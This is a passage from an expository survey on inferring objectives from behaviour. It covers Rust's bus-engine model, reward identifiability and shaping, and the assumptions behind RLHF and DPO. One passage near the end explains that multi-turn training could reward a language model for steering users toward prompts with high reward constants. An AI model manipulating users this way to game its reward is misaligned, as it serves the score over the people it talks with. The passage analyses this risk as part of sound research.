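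Without the shocks, the best policy would be to replace each engine when it reached a threshold mileage and never before. Zurcher's actual replacements ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust considered it inconsistent to account for this spread by adding an error term to the threshold rule, because Zurcher would then be optimising in the model but departing randomly from the optimum in the statistics. He instead included the unseen factors in Zurcher's decision problem. A bad ε₀ might be a broken component, and a bad ε₁ might mean that all the service bays are full.

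Zurcher knows this month's shocks but not next month's, which changes Bellman's equation. The maximum over actions becomes an average of the maximum over possible shocks, and with Gumbel shocks this has a simple form:

V(x) = σ log[ exp(Q(x,keep)/σ) + exp(Q(x,replace)/σ) ]

Q is the expected value of each action, including its future consequences but leaving out the current shock. The probability of replacing an engine is then softmax in Q. Rust estimated the costs as follows:

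1. Use the odometer readings to estimate how far buses travel in a month.
2. Guess RC and the numbers in c.
3. Solve for V at all 90 mileages.
4. Calculate how probable Zurcher's recorded decisions are under this guess.
5. Change the guess to make them more probable, and return to step 3.

This is the nested fixed point algorithm. The fixed point is V, which appears on both sides of Bellman's equation, and the program has to find it again for every guess. With about 16,000 monthly records, each guess took around four minutes on an IBM PC.

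Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 in the newer buses and $7,500 in the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer GMC engines about 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust estimated that monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones, which would explain the early replacements. But he inferred the faster rise from those same replacements, so without maintenance bills to compare it with, the explanation is still a hypothesis.

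Rust couldn't choose the form of c from statistics alone. He tried several curves, and a test against an unrestricted cost function rejected none of them. The curves agreed up to about 300,000 miles and diverged beyond that, where there were few buses. Rust therefore got part of the inferred objective by asking the agent. He showed Zurcher the replacement rates each curve predicted and asked which looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher picked the linear and square-root curves, whose predicted rates level off at 7 or 8% a month.

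### What Rust had to fix in advance

Rust could not estimate the discount factor γ precisely. A lower γ makes Zurcher put off replacing engines, and so does a higher replacement cost RC, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data. Rust fixed γ at 0.9999 and compared the result with γ = 0, which describes a manager who considers only the current month. With a linear cost curve on the newer buses, γ = 0.9999 fits better, and the difference is significant at the 3% level. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated these tests after correcting discrepancies in the data and got essentially the same p-values.

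This result depends on the linear curve. The patient version's advantage in log-likelihood is 2.4 with a linear curve and 0.1 with a cubic one, and it vanishes when c can take any shape, because an impatient Zurcher with different costs could produce any replacement pattern that a patient one would. Rust argued for a high γ on the grounds that γ = 0 requires absurd costs. When both versions are converted into dollars using the same replacement price, monthly running costs on the newer buses rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles in the impatient version, more than thirty times the patient estimate. This is a good argument, but it relies on what we know about buses rather than on Zurcher's decisions.

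The choice of γ affects the model's predictions when prices change. For the 1975 buses, the patient and impatient versions predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The impatient version predicts more replacements than the patient one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Engine prices had barely changed, so past data could not show which version was right.

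Rust also had to assume that Zurcher had rational expectations. The first step of the algorithm estimates how far buses actually travel, and the rest of the calculation treats this estimate as what Zurcher expected. The inference relies heavily on this assumption. If Zurcher had expected the buses to cover more miles than they did, he might have replaced engines early without believing that costs rose quickly, and Rust's method would have attributed the early replacements to quickly rising costs.

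Rust defended the assumption of rational behaviour by pointing out that Zurcher had over 20 years' experience and a job to keep, but experience and incentives don't guarantee accurate beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the objective as known, since a server wants to win the game, and inferred players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. The researchers attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. They could do this only because the objective in tennis is obvious. When neither the objective nor the beliefs are known, choices alone aren't enough to separate them.

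Finally, Rust assumed that once we know a bus's mileage, its shocks in one month don't help predict its shocks in the next. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but it is hard to believe for a bus with a worn part. A test found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15) but rejected it for the newer ones (p = 0.004). Rust suggested that lasting differences between individual buses might explain the rejection.

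### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid solving Bellman's equation for every guess. Taking logs of the softmax formula gives

log[ π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ] = [ Q(s,a) − Q(s,a') ] / σ

so the frequencies of two actions reveal the difference between their values. If Zurcher replaces 5% of engines at some mileage, then keeping the engine is better than replacing it by σ log 19, or about 2.9σ, on average.

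The economist can use the same trick to infer the value of future states from what the agent does in them. The expected value of replacing an engine doesn't depend on its mileage, because the bus starts again from zero, so V(x) equals a constant minus σ log π(replace|x). If Zurcher replaces 1% of engines at one mileage and 5% at another, a bus at the second mileage is worth less by σ log 5, about 1.6σ. With these values, the economist can estimate the costs almost as simply as in McFadden's one-off choices.

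The shortcut needs reliable frequencies in every state. In Rust's data, so few buses had more than 300,000 miles that the estimated replacement rate there could be 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Economists can smooth the frequencies, and Rawat and Rust review later methods that start from rough frequencies and improve them in stages. The shortcut saves computation, but it still relies on rational expectations and Gumbel shocks to infer costs from choices.

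### Unseen reasons or mistakes?

The randomness in softmax choice can represent reasons the observer can't see, as in Rust's model, or the agent's errors, as in Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of IRL. The two interpretations predict the same frequencies for a one-off choice, but different frequencies when choices affect later ones.

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads. Road A leads to a junction with one onward route, and road B leads to a junction with two. All three onward routes have the same average value, σ is 1, and there is no discounting. If the shocks are real reasons, such as that morning's traffic, a driver who takes road B can compare the two onward routes and take the better one. This makes road B worth log 2, about 0.69, more than road A, so the driver takes it two times out of three. If the randomness is error, a second route of the same average value doesn't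 make road B more valuable. Ramachandran and Amir's model calculates Q as if the driver will act optimally later, so it gives the roads equal values and predicts an even split.

Suppose two observers see a driver take road B two-thirds of the time. One thinks the driver's choices vary for unseen reasons and concludes that the roads are equally pleasant. The other thinks they vary because of errors and concludes that road B has some additional attraction worth 0.69. The observers infer different rewards from the same data and the same softmax formula.

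The two accounts also lead to different advice. Forcing Zurcher to follow a mileage threshold would cost the company money if he departed from it because of broken parts and full service bays, but would save money if he departed from it by mistake. Rust assumes the first account in his model, so the model's estimates can't be evidence for that account.

Some economists took positions in between. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay, in which softmax choice arises when learning about the options takes effort and people decide how much to learn. Such people make errors but have good reason not to avoid all of them. McFadden came to put more weight on mistakes of perception, but argued that people protect themselves with simple rules, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting the eye. Forecasts that assume self-interest can then be roughly right even though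 people don't consciously maximise anything.

### Predicting a policy that nobody has tried

Economists make all these assumptions because they want to predict what people will do when conditions change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists with engineers, who typically take the objective and the dynamics as given and look for the best policy. For an economist, the objective is the part that should stay the same when a government changes a tax or a subsidy. This suggests testing an objective estimated from behaviour under the old rules by using it to predict behaviour under new ones.

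Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, review some earlier attempts to validate such models. In 1982, a firm whose pension plan encouraged people to stay until 55 offered older workers a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise estimated a model of workers' objectives from earlier data, and it predicted the effect of the bonus better than a purely statistical model did. In Keane and Wolpin's study of young men's careers, the model of objectives forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but forecast blue-collar employment worse.

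Todd and Wolpin had a cleaner test in PROGRESA, a programme Mexico began in 1997 that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The payments, including some other aid, came to about a quarter of the average family's income. For the evaluation, the programme randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families who had not yet received any payments, then used it to predict what the payments would do.

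No family in these data had ever been paid to send a child to school, but many children could work for wages. The wages a child gives up by going to school are part of the price of schooling, and they varied from family to family. A subsidy lowers the same price, so Todd and Wolpin could use this variation to predict how families would respond to a payment. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), they report that the predictions tracked the experimental results closely.

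This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used for estimation, because the model was not fitted to these results. It supports the model's account of how families respond to the price of schooling, but gives less support to the rest of the objective. Todd and Wolpin chose the exact form of the utility function partly by how well it fitted, and they allowed for three hidden types of household with different preferences. Another utility function that implied the same response to wages could have passed the same test.

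The prediction also required parents to treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's job. Todd and Wolpin could not check this assumption before the programme began, because no family had yet received the subsidy. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, who studied the same programme, allowed the two kinds of income to affect schooling differently, but they needed data from families already receiving the subsidy to do so.

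## Can behaviour single out one objective?

Todd and Wolpin's model correctly predicted the effect of a school subsidy, but another utility function could have made the same prediction. In general, no amount of behaviour singles out one objective without further assumptions. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which is consistent with any behaviour because every policy is optimal under it.

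Suppose a researcher puts a mouse at the fork of a T-shaped maze. A left turn leads to chamber A and a right turn to chamber B, and the mouse stays in the chamber it enters until the trial ends. The trial has a 10% chance of ending each minute, which works like a discount factor of 0.9. The mouse always turns left. It may like chamber A, dislike chamber B, find left turns easier, or have no preference at all.

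Ng and Russell worked out every reward that rationalises a given policy, for rewards that depend only on the state. If the agent takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a,

Σ p(s'|s,a*) V(s') ≥ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

where V is the value of following the observed policy from then on. Since V is a weighted sum of rewards, each condition is a linear inequality. A reward of zero satisfies all of them, and if some reward satisfies them, so does any positive multiple of it. For the mouse, the only requirement is that chamber A be at least as rewarding as chamber B.

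### Rules for choosing among the candidates

Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A linear program can find it, as long as the rewards have upper and lower limits (otherwise doubling every reward would double the margin). In the maze, this rule gives chamber A the highest reward allowed and chamber B the lowest. These extremes come entirely from the rule, since the mouse's behaviour doesn't show preferences that strong.

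Abbeel and Ng avoided having to choose a reward. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s,a), so the value of a policy is w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the features are left turns and minutes in chamber A, the mouse's totals are 1 and 9. A robot with the same totals achieves the same value as the mouse whatever the weights are, so imitation doesn't require knowing them.

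Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. Their Bayesian method multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. This represents the ambiguity more openly but can't remove it. If a liking for left turns and a liking for chamber A predict the same choices, the odds between them after a thousand trials are the same as in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the maximum-margin rule amounts to picking the most probable reward under one particular prior. Rawat and Rust describe that prior as favouring rewards that are zero in most states.

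The margin rule treats the expert's behaviour as a clear winner, which is a problem because real demonstrations are noisy. Brian Ziebart and colleagues made this objection in 2010 and proposed maximum causal entropy instead. Their rule picks the most random of the many policies that can match the expert's feature totals, on the principle that an observer shouldn't assume more structure than the data require. "Causal" means that the rule counts only randomness in the agent's actions. An earlier version from 2008 also counted randomness in the environment, which made the modelled agent seem to enjoy risk.

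### Why entropy leads to the economists' equations

Maximum causal entropy and Rust's model of Harold Zurcher lead to the same formulas from different assumptions. The first assumes as little as possible beyond the observed behaviour, and the second assumes that Zurcher acts partly for reasons the observer can't see.

The entropy of a policy in state s is H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for a certain choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. Ziebart's problem is to maximise expected discounted entropy while matching the expert's feature totals. The standard way to handle such constraints is to attach a multiplier θ to each feature, which turns the problem into maximising the expected value of

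Σ γᵗ [ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

This is an ordinary forward problem with a reward of θ·φ and a bonus for unpredictability, where the multipliers θ are now the reward weights.

When the entropy bonus H is scaled by σ, the agent in each state chooses the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + σH. These are the softmax probabilities, and the maximum is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), the same V(s) that Rust derived from Gumbel shocks.

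The formulas agree because, if those shocks have mean zero, the average shock to an option when the agent chooses it is −σ log π(a|s). A rarely chosen option needs a large favourable shock to be chosen. If Zurcher replaces an engine 5% of the time at some mileage, the average shock in favour of replacement when he does so is about 3σ. Averaging over all the agent's choices gives σH, so the entropy bonus equals the average benefit that Rust's agent gets from the shocks. With two equally good options and σ = 1, both equal log 2, or about 0.69.

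The estimates also agree because, as Rawat and Rust explain, the softmax model makes the observed choices most probable when its feature totals match the expert's, which is Ziebart's constraint. The interpretations still differ. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person would care about the entropy of their own policy, whereas the reason to care about a broken engine part is obvious.

Maximum causal entropy selects a single policy, but it may not select a single reward. If the mouse turns left in 71% of trials and σ = 1, the log-odds of a left turn are 0.9, so any weights that satisfy θ(left turn) + 9θ(minute in A) = 0.9 produce the same policy.

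### How much is missing

As in Hotz and Miller's shortcut, softmax choices reveal only differences between action values within a state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what this leaves open. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v(s) at all. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal (in the softmax sense) with v as its value function:

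r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) v(s')

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state. The maze has three states and four rewards: one for each of the two turns and one for staying in each of the two chambers. The only observed number is the odds of turning left, so three numbers remain free.

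Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s). This reward fits any such policy perfectly, because every state then has value zero and the agent gains nothing by planning ahead. For the mouse, the reward is −0.34 for turning left, −1.24 for turning right and zero for staying put. For Zurcher, it would be about −3σ for replacing an engine at a mileage where he does so 5% of the time. That number only restates how often he replaces engines, and it doesn't predict what he would do if parts became cheaper.

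All the candidates are related by what machine-learning researchers call potential-based reward shaping. Choose a number Φ(s) for each state and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over a whole path, the γΦ(s') from each step cancels the −Φ from the next, so the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't affect that sum, so they don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for optimal policies. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is safe unless we know more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result back to Porteus in 1975.

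Suppose a mouse in the maze initially gets 0.9 from turning left and nothing from anything else. If Φ is −1 in chamber A and zero elsewhere, turning left now earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and each minute in chamber A earns −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. The new reward describes a mouse that likes chamber A instead of left turns.

| | Likes left turns | Likes chamber A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for turning left | 0.9 | 0 |
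| Reward for turning right | 0 | 0 |
| Reward per minute in A | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward per minute in B | 0 | 0 |
| Left turns in the original maze | 71% | 71% |
| Left turns after swapping the chambers | 71% | 29% |

No number of trials in the original maze can distinguish these two mice. But if the researcher swaps the chambers, so that a left turn leads to B, one mouse keeps turning left and the other mostly turns right.

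This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell, whose result holds in every environment if the shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. The penalty of 0.9 for entering chamber A would then apply to the right turn after the swap, and the mouse would still go left 71% of the time. In the table, however, the reward depends only on the state and the action, so the penalty has become a fixed part of the reward for turning left. Left turns always led to A in the original maze, so the observer can't tell whether the penalty is for the turn or for the chamber.

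Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour. If a barrier lowers the reward for turning left by 0.5, both mice will turn left 60% of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by economists on which predictions have this property. An observer who needs only those predictions doesn't have to identify the objective.

### Filling the gap, and what it costs

Economists usually supply the missing information by choosing an anchor action in each state, one whose reward they already know. Rawat and Rust trace this approach to several earlier papers, including Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Substituting the known rewards into Cao and colleagues' formula gives one equation per state, which is enough to solve for v and then for the other rewards.

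A model with the wrong anchor still fits the original data perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the error from that data. Suppose the observer assumes that turning right and staying in either chamber are all worth zero. The calculation then gives 0.9 for turning left. If the mouse actually likes chamber A, the observer will predict 71% left turns after the swap, when the true figure is 29%.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. The study fixes the reward for quitting at zero, which seems reasonable for a reader who has lost interest, but less so for one who runs out of money at a cliffhanger and is frustrated at having to stop.

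Another option is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not the action. Justin Fu and colleagues used this assumption in 2018 to learn rewards that could carry over to new dynamics. When two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled, the learned reward let it develop a new crawling gait, while a method that had built the old dynamics into what it learned failed completely. Their guarantee of recovering the reward also requires deterministic dynamics. The state-only assumption implies that the mouse likes chamber A, whereas the anchor above implied that it likes left turns, so the same 71% supports opposite predictions about the swap.

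It is better to collect data that can tell the candidates apart. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps show when this fails. If one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, that wrong reward fits the behaviour in both. Swapping the chambers shows whether the mouse likes A or left turns, but not whether it would rather be at the fork than in a chamber, because neither maze gives it that choice.

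A second environment also lets us test whether the agent has a single objective. In one environment, for any policy that gives each action a positive probability, there is a reward that fits it, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent has an objective. With two environments and enough actions, there may be no single reward that explains the agent's choices in both.

Using two environments requires a stronger assumption about the agent, which must have the same reward in both and know how each one works. A mouse that hasn't noticed the swap will keep turning left to reach chamber A, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes left turns. The environments must also differ substantially, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the measured frequencies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

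*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the observer choose the environments. The algorithm searches for dynamics under which the agent's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and the agent then gives a demonstration under those dynamics. In one test, the algorithm could choose among 100 random mazes with 49 cells each, and a simulated expert had three possible goals, each with a different reward. The reward learned from 20 demonstrations in the chosen mazes worked as well across the mazes as the reward learned from 100 demonstrations collected by going through the mazes in turn.

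The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach. Successful demonstrations alone would not reveal this.

That version skipped the warm-up phase that Villin and colleagues' guarantees require. With the warm-up, the algorithm needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The expert chose by softmax with a known σ, and its reward was a weighted sum of known features. Even under these conditions, an error remains in any new environment that depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

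Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy, and keep every reward that respects all the limits. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A constant reward always stays in the set because no demonstrator falls short under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need an extra rule to exclude it, as Ng and Russell did in 2000.

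### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

All these remedies depend on knowing how the agent's behaviour follows from its reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when the observer has to learn that too. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

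Far too many pairs pass this test. For a mouse that always turns left, they include:

- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the mouse does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the mouse does
- a planner that turns left whatever the reward, and a reward of zero for everything

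Any reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can be wrong in a different way in each.

When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward generates the policy and takes little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But each pair in the list adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so the absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

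Simplicity can't even determine whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. Reversing the signs of both the correct planner and the correct reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. An assistant that accepted the reversed pair would pursue the opposite of what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being is more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They argue that a reasonable account has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the account would have to include somebody's judgement on that. The argument is plausible, but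 the result about reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the reversed pair, though it leaves open exactly which mistakes they make. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2019, learning the planner from data. One version started from noisy rationality and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties.

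*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that different data sources may provide complementary information about a reward. Rust informally used a second source when he asked Zurcher which cost curve looked right. But answering a question is also behaviour, and learning from the answer requires assuming that the person understands the question and is trying to answer truthfully.

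Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and believe that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he will. The two objectives are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would work only if the program's variables represented what their names suggest, and Alice's brain has no named variables.

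## What does learning from human comparisons assume?

Rust questioned Zurcher only where the records were insufficient. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers rely on asking people throughout, because they infer the reward from raters' comparisons.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons for tasks that people can recognise but not perform. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, and it is unclear how to write a reward for one. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the robot a backflip. Similarly, in language tasks, choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

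### The rater's choice as an inverse problem

The state is a prompt x with two responses, A and B, and the rater's action is to pick one. The unknown objective is a reward r(x,y) for giving response y to prompt x. The usual choice model is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is McFadden's logit with two options. His formula gives A a probability of exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) produces the line above. With the noise scale σ fixed at 1, A is chosen 73% of the time when its reward is 1 higher than B's, 88% when it is 2 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

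*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that the formula assumes every response has a fixed true value and each rater's personal bias acts as McFadden's unseen shock. Normally distributed biases would give a slightly different curve, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. As with Zurcher, the formula doesn't show whether the 27% who picked B had a reason or made a mistake.

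Rawat points out that the model is much stricter than GARP, the economists' consistency test, which only rules out contradictions. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between their scores add up.

Bradley–Terry also estimates how much better a response is from how often raters pick it. If 99% of raters prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, the implied gap is 4.6. If a dangerous error in another answer is so hard to spot that only 60% of raters prefer the safe version, the gap is 0.4. The typo then counts as more than ten times as bad as the dangerous error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

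### From comparisons to a language model

The standard pipeline for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons.

1. Make a reference model. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
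2. Sample responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI collected between four and nine responses, mostly from models trained in this way.
3. Collect comparisons. A contractor ranked the responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.
4. Fit the reward model. This is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting text. Training adjusts it to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, by minimising the average of −log P(preferred beats rejected).
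5. Train the language model. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty discourages departures from the reference model.

The ranking in step 3 saves time, but a contractor who ranks A above B and B above C can't also report preferring C to A. A single ranking therefore can't contain the cycles that Houthakker's condition was designed to detect.

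The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; updated November 2026) still formulates RLHF this way, with one score for the whole response, no discounting and usually no further states. The training around it has grown. The open model Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, and leading developers now train in many rounds. For mathematics and code, they also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Nobody has to infer that objective, so optimizing it is an ordinary forward problem. Comparisons remain important for qualities that are hard to write down, such as style. Some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train several specialist models and then train a single model to match them, so whatever the specialists learned from raters reaches the final model indirectly.

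### The penalised optimum

For each prompt x, step 5 tries to find the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

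To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r in the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is the KL divergence from π*, and its lowest value is zero, when π = π*. So π* is the optimum.

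This is softmax choice with each response weighted by its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the penalty would amount to the entropy bonus in Ziebart's method, with β in place of σ.

Suppose the reference model gives response A 20% of the time and response B 80% of the time, and raters prefer A in 73% of comparisons, so the inferred reward gap is 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A only 40% of the time, so B remains more common even though raters prefer A. With β = 0.5 it gives A 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. The same inferred reward can therefore lead to very different behaviour, depending on the β that developers choose.

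### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for r to remove a step from the pipeline. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ]))

Everything on the right side of the formula is a probability that a language model can compute. Developers can therefore adjust π directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In the example with β = 0.5, A's probability rose from 20% to 65% and B's fell from 80% to 35%. Putting these numbers into the formula gives back a gap of 1.

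Hotz and Miller's shortcut used similar algebra, but it assumed that Zurcher was already choosing optimally. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead treats the model in training as optimal for some reward, and trains it so that this implied reward fits the raters' choices as well as possible. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this excludes no reward that the Bradley–Terry model could distinguish from those that remain.

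That guarantee requires a policy flexible enough to represent the optimum. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can capture the raters' preferences well. A separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the choice model is wrong. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard method. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning is still used in practice even though it is harder to run.

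Another objection, which Sun and colleagues attribute to Azar and colleagues, concerns preferences that look certain because raters usually compare each pair only once, leaving the preferred response with one win and no losses. An infinite reward gap fits that result best. DPO can approach this gap by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty stops restraining the model. The formula doesn't prevent this, although fitting many pairs at once limits the effect.

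### The missing constant

Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices can't be used to determine the overall level of reward for that prompt. Adding any number f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so each prompt has one free number. This is the one-step version of the gap that Cao and colleagues found, where each state had one free number.

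The constant doesn't change the penalised optimum either. Adding it multiplies every term exp(r/β) for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z(x). It also doesn't change which of several responses to one prompt scores highest.

Comparing scores across prompts is not valid. Rawat illustrates this with a small version of Zurcher's problem, in which the mileage serves as the prompt. He starts from known rewards, computes the penalised optimum, and uses DPO's formula to recover the rewards.

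| Mileage | Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The difference between keeping and replacing is correct in both rows of each pair, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high mileage. But the recovered rewards make keeping an old engine look slightly better than keeping a new one, and they make replacement seem to cost more when the engine is new. Someone who compared reward scores across prompts to find the ones a language model answers worst could be misled in the same way.

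The constant can also matter in a conversation. In the standard pipeline, prompts come from a fixed dataset, so a model can't raise its score by influencing which prompts it gets. But if its responses influence what the user writes next, and training adds up the scores across turns, the model is rewarded for steering the user towards prompts with high constants. The raters never expressed a preference for those prompts, because they only compared responses to the same prompt.

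Even with fixed prompts, the constant can make training less stable. If every response to one prompt scores about 10 and every response to another scores about −10, training on the raw scores pushes the model toward whatever it writes for the first prompt and away from whatever it writes for the second. These pushes cancel on average but add noise, so developers subtract a baseline. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted all the scores by one number so that the contractors' responses averaged zero. This sets the overall level of the scores but not the level for each prompt.

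Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which would supply the missing information. In their experiments this improved the reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were too similar to tell apart. But their rater was an existing reward model, which could compare any two responses by their scores. A person may have no settled view on whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem.

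### Is Bradley–Terry necessary?

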